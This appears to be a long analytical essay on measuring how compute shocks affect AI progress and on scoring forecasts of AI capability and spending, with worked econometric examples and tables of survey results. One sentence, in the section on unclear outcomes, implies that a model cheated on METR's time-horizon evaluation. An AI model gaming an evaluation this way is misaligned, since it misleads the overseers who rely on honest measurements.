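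The size of a shock can matter because a system has a tipping point, such as the limit on chip supply. In Gouriéroux and Lee (2023), *Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions and Local Projections*, the response depends on how close the system is to such a point and on whether the shock is large enough to push the system past it.

### Tracing the response month by month

Most recent studies use local projections, which Òscar Jordà introduced in 2005. The researcher runs one regression for the outcome a month after the shock, another for the outcome two months after, and so on. The shock's coefficients, in order, trace the response. The method doesn't require a model of the whole economy, but each extra month of delay leaves fewer usable observations.

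The simplest local projection has one coefficient for both gains and losses. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2025) explain in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* that, if the true response is asymmetric, this coefficient is a weighted average of the effects of small changes at different sizes of shock. No weight is negative, so the estimate has the right sign if all the true effects point the same way. This guarantee no longer holds if the researcher adds a squared term to a relationship that is not quadratic.

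The weights depend only on the shocks, so researchers can calculate them before looking at outcomes. The total weight on gains is the slope from regressing $x^{+}$ on $x$. For two series of news about American military spending, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller found much more weight on increases than on cuts, largely because of a huge increase at the start of the Korean War in 1950. An estimate from those series therefore mostly reflects the effects of military build-ups and provides little evidence about the effects of cuts.

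Mumtaz and Piffer (2022), in *Impulse response estimation via flexible local projections*, estimated the shape of the response from the data instead of assuming it. They combined many small decision trees, each of which splits the data by simple rules, and found that the effects of negative financial shocks grow more than proportionally with size, while those of positive shocks do not. A straight-line estimate would therefore understate the damage from a severe financial shock. If lending to AI companies behaves the same way, the mild consequences of the 2026 debt sell-off are a poor guide to a crisis several times as large.

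*Semiparametric Local Projections* (Gonçalves, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent method. The method fits a flexible curve that predicts the later outcome from the current price and recent history. It then calculates how the average prediction would change if every price in the data were higher by the size of the shock, and corrects for errors in the curve. The researchers fit the curve on some stretches of time and apply it to others, so that they don't judge it on the data they used to fit it.

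Economists tried the flexible method on American petrol prices since 1974. For inflation, it gave similar results to an ordinary local projection. A 1 per cent shock to petrol prices raised inflation by about 0.05 percentage points that month, and the effect had almost gone two months later. For car sales, the ordinary method implied that people bought more cars in the first months after petrol became more expensive, which is hard to believe. The flexible method showed no clear change for three months and then a lasting fall. After a year, the ordinary method's estimate of the fall was 28 per cent as large as the flexible method's.

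A straight line can therefore be adequate for one outcome of a shock and misleading for another. Even if chip rents responded symmetrically to rises and falls in AI spending, capability might not.

Gonçalves and colleagues also found a problem with a common test for state dependence, which estimates separate responses for good and bad times. If the outcome affects whether times are classed as good or bad, the estimates are biased, and more data do not remove the bias. A test that compared the effects of AI spending shocks during chip shortages and gluts could have this problem, because spending helps cause the shortages.

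### How many AI shocks there are

To run any of these tests on AI, a researcher needs shocks with known dates, an earlier expectation to measure each shock against, a regular series of outcomes, and enough positive and negative shocks. The main candidates since 2022 are listed below. The 2026 chip shortage is left out because it built up too gradually to have a clear date.

| Date | Event | Sign | Measure of the surprise |
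|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First US chip controls | loss | none agreed |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip controls | loss | none agreed |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek sell-off | loss | market prices |
| February 2025 | Alphabet's 2025 budget | gain | analysts' forecasts |
| April 2025 | Licence rule for the H20 | loss | none agreed |
| January 2026 | Rule allowing H200 sales | gain | none agreed |
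| February 2026 | Alphabet's 2026 budget | gain | analysts' forecasts |
| July to September 2026 | Training pauses | loss | companies' private plans |
| October 2026 | AI debt sell-off | loss | market prices |
| November 2026 | Rule on renting chips abroad | loss | none agreed |

Few of the seven losses and three gains are usable. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) begins only after the first controls. The events of October and November 2026 are too recent to have affected a model. The largest companies barely changed their spending after either sell-off, so it is unclear whether the sell-offs were losses of compute. Few H200s reached China. That leaves perhaps two or three usable events of each kind.

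The remaining events also hit different developers. The chip rules affected Chinese laboratories, the pauses affected OpenAI and Anthropic, and the budgets affected Alphabet. Differences between the companies could therefore explain any difference between the losses and the gains.

Some of the shocks overlap. Alphabet announced its 2025 budget eight days after Nvidia's record fall, so either event could have caused any change in capability over the following year. Alphabet's budget surprises are also not independent of its progress, since companies spend more when their models are improving. Economists who study oil usually assume that American output does not affect the oil price within the same month or quarter. The corresponding assumption, that AI progress does not affect AI budgets within the same period, is hard to defend.

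The outcome series are short too. The ECI covers fewer than 50 months and Zhu's index of token prices only 19, whereas Kilian and Vigfusson had 139 quarters of data on output and 419 months on unemployment. The smallest sample in Gonçalves and colleagues' simulations had 250 observations, or almost 21 years of monthly data, and their confidence intervals were somewhat too narrow even with larger samples. Herbst and Johannsen (2025), discussing Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller's paper, stress that non-linear responses also affect how reliable estimates are in small samples.

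An ordinary local projection would not weight the ten shocks equally either. Suppose each of the three gains is 3 units and each of the seven losses is 1 unit. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller's formula then gives the gains 75 per cent of the weight. The estimate would mostly describe the boom, and anyone who used it to predict a bust would be assuming symmetry.

### How large an asymmetry would have to be

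A simple calculation shows how little we can learn from so few events. Suppose every shock either halves or doubles the number of chips a leading developer planned to buy that year. By the rough arithmetic used earlier for an investment bust, halving the purchase lowers the developer's ECI score by 2.7 points after a year and doubling it raises the score by 3.2, an average effect of about 3 points. Suppose also that without a shock, the developer's progress over a year typically differs from the forecast by 2 points (one standard deviation). This is optimistic, because the margin of error on a single score is a few points.

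With $n_{+}$ gains and $n_{-}$ losses, the smallest difference between their effects that a researcher could expect to detect is roughly

$$D = 2.8 \times 2 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{+}} + \frac{1}{n_{-}}}$$

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The last column shows how unequal the effects would have to be to be detected if their average were 3 points and losses had the larger effect.

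| Events of each sign | Smallest detectable difference | Effect of a loss and of a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 5.8 and 0.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 points | 5.0 and 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 4.3 and 1.8 |
| 50 | 1.1 points | 3.6 and 2.4 |
| 250 | 0.5 points | 3.3 and 2.8 |

With two gains and two losses, the test could be expected to detect an asymmetry only if gains had almost no effect. With four of each, losses would need to have five times the effect of gains. Detecting the half-point difference in the arithmetic would take about 250 of each. Finding no significant asymmetry in today's data would therefore be very weak evidence that gains and losses have equal effects.

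The rarer sign sets the limit. With only one gain, the detectable difference never falls below 5.6 points, however many losses there are.

An error in the expected path does even more harm. If a researcher expects one point too little progress, every gain looks one point larger than it was and every loss one point smaller, which creates a false difference of two points. Suppose the ECI's growth had sped up from 8 points a year to 15, but a researcher still expected 8. A shock that lowered a developer's gain that year by 3 points would then seem to have raised it by 4. The oil models that left out falls had the same weakness, because they too compared shocks with the wrong baseline. A long record of periods without shocks would fix the error, but more events would not.

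### Designs that could do better

Comparing laboratories at the same date removes much of this problem, because a change in the general pace of progress affects them all. Let $s_i$ be laboratory $i$'s exposure to a shock, such as the share of its compute that comes from one struggling cloud company. The regression becomes

$$y_{i,t+h} = a_i + d_t + \beta_h^{+}s_i x_t^{+} + \beta_h^{-}s_i x_t^{-} + e_{i,t+h}$$

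where $a_i$ allows for lasting differences between laboratories and $d_t$ for whatever happens to all of them at once, such as the spread of reasoning training. Suppose one laboratory rents 60 per cent of its chips from a company that fails and another rents 10 per cent. If the first then falls 3 points further behind its usual path than the second, the estimated effect of losing everything is 3 divided by 0.5, or 6 points.

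As with the chip controls, this comparison gives too large an estimate if the second laboratory gets the chips that the first has lost. Laboratories with risky suppliers may also differ from others in ways that affect how well they cope. Ten laboratories hit by one shock do not provide ten independent shocks. Comparing countries, with the chip controls as a possible natural experiment, is even harder because there are only two large groups and nearly all the changes have been losses for the same group.

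Delays at individual data centres would provide many more events. The announced opening date is the expectation, and the gap between it and the actual date is the surprise, with late openings counted as losses and early ones as gains. Satellite images can date some openings even if the company does not. Late openings seem to be much more common, though. With 60 late and 10 early openings, the smallest detectable difference would be 1.9 points per standard shock, which is better than with ten of each but still limited by the small number of early openings. Most single delays are also too small to affect a finished model noticeably, so the number of experiments completed would be a better outcome to measure.

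Financial markets offer even more observations. Four large companies report their spending plans every quarter. Researchers could measure the surprise in each report against analysts' forecasts or, once chip futures trade, by how much their prices move within an hour of the announcement, as economists do with oil futures and OPEC meetings. The four companies often report within days of each other, so the 16 rounds of results from early 2023 to October 2026 amount to about 16 separate events rather than 64. These could show whether chip prices react differently to good and bad news about spending, but models change too slowly for this approach to work for capability.

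A large laboratory could learn most by running an experiment on itself. It could choose research teams at random and give some of them more compute for a few months, some less, and leave the rest alone. The unchanged group is essential. Without it, the laboratory would learn how teams with more compute compare with teams with less, but not whether the difference came from the gain or the loss. The asymmetry is

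$$(\bar{y}_{\text{more}} - \bar{y}_{\text{same}}) - (\bar{y}_{\text{same}} - \bar{y}_{\text{less}}) = \bar{y}_{\text{more}} + \bar{y}_{\text{less}} - 2\bar{y}_{\text{same}}$$

where each $\bar{y}$ is a group's average result. Because the unchanged group counts twice, it should be twice as large as each of the others. With 80 teams split 20, 40 and 20, the laboratory could detect an asymmetry of about 1.25 times the normal variation between teams. That is still a large difference, and the result would apply to single teams over a few months, not to a whole company that loses its funding. But the laboratory would know what each team had expected to receive, which is exactly what is missing from the public record.

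## Scoring forecasts of AI progress and spending for direction and probability

Laboratories rarely publish what they expect, so researchers who want to measure a shock have to compare outcomes with public forecasts. Errors in those forecasts make their estimates of the shock less accurate.

### Why predicting "up" shows no skill

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the coming year's AI progress in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the outcomes. The median forecaster expected five benchmark scores, the combined revenue of three developers and public concern about technology to rise, and all seven did. This isn't evidence of skill, because someone who answered "up" to every question would have done as well.

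A forecaster who always predicted a rise would also have been right about the hyperscalers' capital spending in every year from 2022 to 2026 except 2023. Asking whether growth will be above or below trend is more useful, because a forecaster who always gives the same answer will be right only about half the time.

The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann published the standard test of directional forecasts in 1992. It compares the share of correct forecasts with the share that would be correct by chance. Suppose an analyst makes 40 quarterly forecasts of whether spending will grow faster than its trend:

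| | Growth above trend | Growth below trend |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast "above" | 16 | 8 |
| Forecast "below" | 6 | 10 |

The analyst was right 26 times, a hit rate $\hat P$ of 65 per cent. She forecast "above" in a share $p_f = 0.6$ of quarters, and growth was above trend in a share $p_y = 0.55$. Forecasts unrelated to the outcomes would be right in a share

$$P^* = p_f\,p_y + (1-p_f)(1-p_y) = 0.33 + 0.18 = 0.51$$

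The test divides the difference between the two by its standard error:

$$S = \frac{\hat P - P^*}{\sqrt{V - V^*}}, \qquad V = \frac{P^*(1-P^*)}{n}$$

$$V^* = \frac{(2p_y-1)^2 p_f(1-p_f) + (2p_f-1)^2 p_y(1-p_y)}{n} + \frac{4\,p_f\,p_y(1-p_f)(1-p_y)}{n^2}$$

$V^*$ corrects for estimating the two shares from the same forecasts. Here $S$ is 1.84, and forecasts unrelated to the outcomes would do this well about 3 per cent of the time. With half as many forecasts in the same proportions, $S$ would be 1.32, which could easily arise by luck.

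A forecaster who always predicts "up" on a series that rises 90 per cent of the time has a much higher hit rate than this analyst. But chance would also give him 90 per cent, so the test's numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, so the test can't produce a result.

The test counts narrow and huge misses the same, and its simple form assumes that one quarter's result doesn't affect the next. Whoever runs it also has to choose the baseline in advance, because the choice can change the result. For example, the hyperscalers' 2026 spending was far above analysts' forecasts but close to its own trend.

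### Scores for probabilities

Directional tests ignore how confident a forecaster is. For yes-or-no events, the most common alternative is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A 68 per cent forecast scores $0.32^2 \approx 0.10$ if the event happens and $0.68^2 \approx 0.46$ if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent will score 0.25.

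The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$, her expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. If she believes 68 per cent but states 90 to sound confident, she adds about 0.05 to her expected score.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It is also proper, but it punishes misplaced certainty much more:

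| Stated probability | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 1.14 |
| 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Someone who gives an event no chance at all receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

For quantities such as revenue or dates, a forecaster can give a whole distribution. Let $F(x)$ be the stated probability that the outcome is at most $x$, and $y$ the actual outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

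$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right)^2 dx$$

where the second term is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every yes-or-no question of the form "will it be at most $x$?". For a forecaster who names a single number with complete certainty, it equals the size of the error.

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A good score also requires telling likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who gives every event the same probability, equal to the long-run frequency of such events, may be perfectly calibrated but can't do this.

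Calibration can also vary by subject. *The knowability of the future* analysed about a million prediction-market contracts and found that prices were highly calibrated overall. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 292 million trades and found biases that depend on the subject and the time left on the contract. A market with a good general record could therefore be badly calibrated on questions about AI.

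### When the outcome is unclear

Suppose a forecaster gave a 68 per cent chance that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would exceed 16 hours. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.46 using METR's lower estimate of 11.3 hours and 0.10 using its higher estimate of more than 270 hours, a difference that has nothing to do with the forecaster's skill. Even if the model had not cheated, METR had too few long tasks to determine whether the time horizon exceeded 16 hours.

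When a measure is near its ceiling, forecasters should also adjust their probabilities for errors in the recorded answer, because the score depends on that record. If the recorded answer will be wrong 20 per cent of the time, a forecaster who is 90 per cent sure that the true answer is "yes" should state 74 per cent.

Sometimes the measure used to score a forecast disappears. The AI Digest survey included a question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April 2025, so the organisers had to leave the question unscored.

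Another solution is to let people vote on the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel to predict what share of panellists will choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that even the question's slow scenario describes something close to human-level AI. The vote will produce a clear answer, but a panellist who forecasts AI progress correctly can still misjudge how colleagues will describe it.

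### Experts and superforecasters

The Institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants. There were 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records, and 89 experts in subjects such as AI or pandemics. Of the 172 questions, 38 have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group gave to what AI actually achieved:

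| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each row counts as one yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score is 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Both groups would have scored much better by forecasting 50 per cent every time.

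These were the tournament's biggest surprises, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or a continuing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't beat the continuing-trend rule either.

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times the actual amount.

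The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. In April and May 2026 it asked for forecasts of the longest 80 per cent time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

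Measured in doublings, almost nine tenths of the growth that experts expected by December occurred within 18 days. Their forecast implied one doubling about every seven months, METR's long-run rate, although the recent rate was much faster. The question doesn't resolve until the end of December, but the public's median forecast is already too low unless METR revises its result.

The median expert also expected the first AI system with an eight-hour time horizon at 80 per cent success by 2030. If the record reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in September 2027. Both forecasts can be right only if progress slows sharply.

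An earlier survey went out of date just as quickly. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so the error for 2026 was about three problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts had expected about two.

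Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. If a joint proof counts, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.90 and a logarithmic score of 3.0.

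### Surveys and AI 2027

The AI Digest respondents expected short timelines and were much closer on benchmarks:

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
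| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion a year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI announced results for its o3 model around the time of the survey. These raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 per cent and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7 per cent, so some respondents had much less progress left to forecast than the table suggests.

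The revenue figure that the organisers gave respondents was also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was far too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Respondents also gave a 60 per cent probability that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its own models on cybersecurity, 30 per cent on biological and similar weapons, and 65 per cent on autonomy. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 per cent. Three questions are far too few to judge calibration.

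AI progress in 2025 was slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, compared with a predicted 85 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Compute was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run.

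The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical path from the group's original model that reaches full coding automation as early as the scenario does. But it was 0.66 times as fast as the line on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

*AI 2027* is also a story, so nobody can grade its probabilities. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. A median forecast implies a 50% chance that events come later, so a delay of a year or two is only weak evidence against the forecast behind the story.

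Some of its predictions for 2026 are still open. On its typical path, the leading company earns $55 billion a year, and OpenAI had reached $50 billion by the end of November. The 80 per cent time horizon on the same path reaches about three working weeks by the end of the year, almost 40 times the Mythos result from May.

### Dates that move

Most forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can't be scored yet, but researchers can check how forecasters revise them. If a forecaster uses all the available information, revisions to the probability of an event should be unpredictable. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that the forecaster is reacting too slowly to new information.

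The *AI 2027* team has moved its expected dates both later and earlier, with no steady drift. According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, the team's dates became later during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in the first quarter of 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that their dates were slightly earlier still by August.

The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, changes as people revise their answers. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* noted that a combination of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market, put an even chance on artificial general intelligence by 2030. Even a large change in that date would not show that the earlier forecast was wrong, because new information may have justified the change and the actual date will not be known until such a system arrives.

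### Forecasts of capital spending

Investment analysts have a poor recent record on AI spending. Only the 2025 forecasts in this table have resolved:

| Forecast | Amount ($ billion) | Actual or latest expected ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts, for Alphabet in 2025 | under 60 | 91.4 |
| Alphabet's own plan for 2025 | 75 | 91.4 |
| Analysts, for Alphabet in 2026 | 119.5 | 195 to 205 |
| Four largest companies' plans for 2026 | at least 640 | 720 to 740 |
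| Aschenbrenner, AI infrastructure in 2026 | 520 | 650 to 700 |

The last forecast comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* reports that spending is likely to exceed his forecast by 25 to 35 per cent. The analysts' error for Alphabet's 2026 spending was much larger, although they made their forecast much closer to the event. The comparison is imperfect, because total spending is easier to forecast than one company's budget.

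All five forecasts were too low, but their errors are not independent. The first two forecasts concern the same budget, and the fourth row covers the plans of four companies, including Alphabet.

### Whether the errors lean one way

The direction of the errors depends on who made the forecast. General panels and investment analysts have mostly forecast too low, while *AI 2027* overestimated capability in 2025. In the table of AI Digest forecasts, five of the six outcomes were above the median forecast, but two of those five were very close to it. If each outcome were equally likely to fall above or below the median, at least five of six would fall above it 11 per cent of the time.

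Errors about AI also tend to occur together. A forecaster who underestimates progress in general will be too low on mathematics, programming and revenue alike. If $n$ errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty errors with a correlation of 0.5 count for only about two.

Some of the experts Astral Codex Ten describes therefore see 2022 to 2026 as one large miss, which need not continue. Others think superforecasters' usual method, starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly, works poorly for AI. The *AI 2027* results don't settle which group is right, because they show only that forecasters who reject that method can make forecasts that are too high.

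Forecasters can also predict compute well and still misjudge its effect. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast advanced AI from separate estimates of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. According to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on spending and on computation per dollar. But she expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, and he puts the actual rate at 200 per cent. Compounded over five years, those rates produce gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold respectively.

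*AI 2027* made the opposite error from Cotra's forecast. Compute was mostly on schedule, but capability was behind. A study that used either forecast as its baseline would find an effect of compute that did not exist. The effect would be positive with Cotra's forecast and negative with *AI 2027*.

Participants in the Institute's 2022 tournament forecast chip prices and spending on the largest training run. By 2023, these forecasts already looked inaccurate against Epoch AI's estimates, according to Hadshar. The participants made their forecasts later than Cotra did, and for an earlier date.

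### Forecasts with a condition

A forecast of how AI would respond to a shock has to be conditional. A forecaster might give AI a 50 per cent chance of reaching some milestone by 2030 if investment continues, but only a 20 per cent chance if the market crashes. The 30-point difference is the predicted effect of the crash if nothing else differs between the two cases.

If no crash comes, nobody will learn whether AI would have reached the milestone after one, so only the 50 per cent forecast can be scored. A forecaster who had instead given the milestone a 45 per cent chance after a crash would have the same record, despite predicting an effect only a sixth as large. Astral Codex Ten notes that prediction markets have to refund conditional bets if the condition isn't met.

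Forecasters have little reason to be careful about unlikely conditions, because a conditional forecast is scored only if its condition occurs. If a chip embargo has a 5 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who misstates her conditional probability by 30 points raises her expected Brier score by only 0.0045, compared with 0.09 if the embargo were certain.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not give the causal effect. If lenders abandon AI companies because models have stopped improving, slow progress would follow the crash without being caused by it. Forecasters can reduce this problem by adding conditions, such as recent benchmark results, but each condition leaves fewer cases to score. The Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens in both branches.

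In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20.5 per cent chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress if AI does better than human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The median superforecaster gave 18 per cent. METR found in tests in late 2026 that models were still weak at work that needs judgement, so nobody can score these conditional forecasts yet.

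The same participants said they would learn little from above-human scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many already expected such scores by 2027. That condition arguably came true in 2025, when the best score passed the human baseline of 1. But forecasts that hardly change with a condition provide little information about the response to it.

The AI Futures Project comes closer to a forecast about compute. If progress continues at 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, AI would go from full coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. If growth in training compute and staff slows as expected, the dates become mid-2028 to mid-2030. At most one of these paths will occur, and the project changes compute and staff together, so comparing the paths doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Published forecasts of the effects of an embargo or a market crash are much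 harder to find.

### Forecasting an asymmetric response

If losses of compute would delay AI more than equal gains would speed it up, a forecast should have a longer tail on the late side, though its median may not change. In the earlier example, a milestone is 38 months away on trend, 75 months away if growth halves and 19 months away if growth doubles. With a 60 per cent chance of staying on trend and 20 per cent for each alternative, the median is still 38 months but the average is about 42, so a forecast that gives only the median leaves out the asymmetry.

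In December 2025, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50 per cent by mid-2032 and 90 per cent by 2085. The gap between the second and third dates is more than ten times as long as the gap between the first and second. A possible slowdown in compute is one reason for the long tail, but he also allowed for mistakes in his model and shortages of data, so the tail's length doesn't measure the effect of compute.

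The panel's forecast for AI companies' value per employee in 2026 leans towards an increase from the late 2025 figure of $14.2 million. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of $13 million or less and a 25 per cent chance of $21 million or more.

Forecasts can vary widely around a panel's median. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts came from experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. A distribution for the whole panel has to include both, or it will give too little probability to extreme outcomes.

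Scoring rules differ in how much they reward accurate probabilities for extreme outcomes. Suppose a milestone may come one year early, on time or three years late. Forecaster A gives these outcomes probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 per cent, and forecaster B gives them 10, 70 and 20 per cent. Both forecasts have the same median outcome, which is on time.

| Outcome | Error of the median | CRPS, A | CRPS, B | Logarithmic, A | Logarithmic, B |
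|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year early | 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| On time | 0 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Three years late | 3 | 2.44 | 1.93 | 2.30 | 1.61 |

The error of the median can't distinguish A from B. If B's probabilities are correct, B does about 5 per cent better on average on the other two scores. But A, who ignored the tail, still gets the better CRPS 80 per cent of the time, because the late outcome is rare. Showing that B is better therefore takes many comparable forecasts.

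A researcher who cares mainly about long delays can give those outcomes more weight:

$$\text{CRPS}_w = \int w(x)\left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right)^2 dx$$

This score stays proper as long as the researcher fixes the weights $w(x)$ before knowing the outcome. If she instead waits for a crash and scores only the forecasts that preceded it, the best score will go to whoever predicted a crash most strongly, even if they predict one every year. Sebastian Lerch and colleagues called this problem the "forecaster's dilemma" in 2017. Forecasters who expect to be scored this way do best by exaggerating the risk of a crash.

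Changing the weights after the results are known can also alter a grade, even without bad intent. The AI Futures Project's grade of 65 per cent for *AI 2027* gives each category of prediction equal weight. If each of the 15 predictions counts equally, the average is 75 per cent and the median 84. Seven of the 15 concern compute, which the project considers less informative about the pace of progress than direct measures of capability. The argument is reasonable, but the project published it alongside the results, and the choice moves the grade by up to 19 points. In a study of compute shocks, the compute predictions would deserve more weight.

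*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of Aschenbrenner's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.
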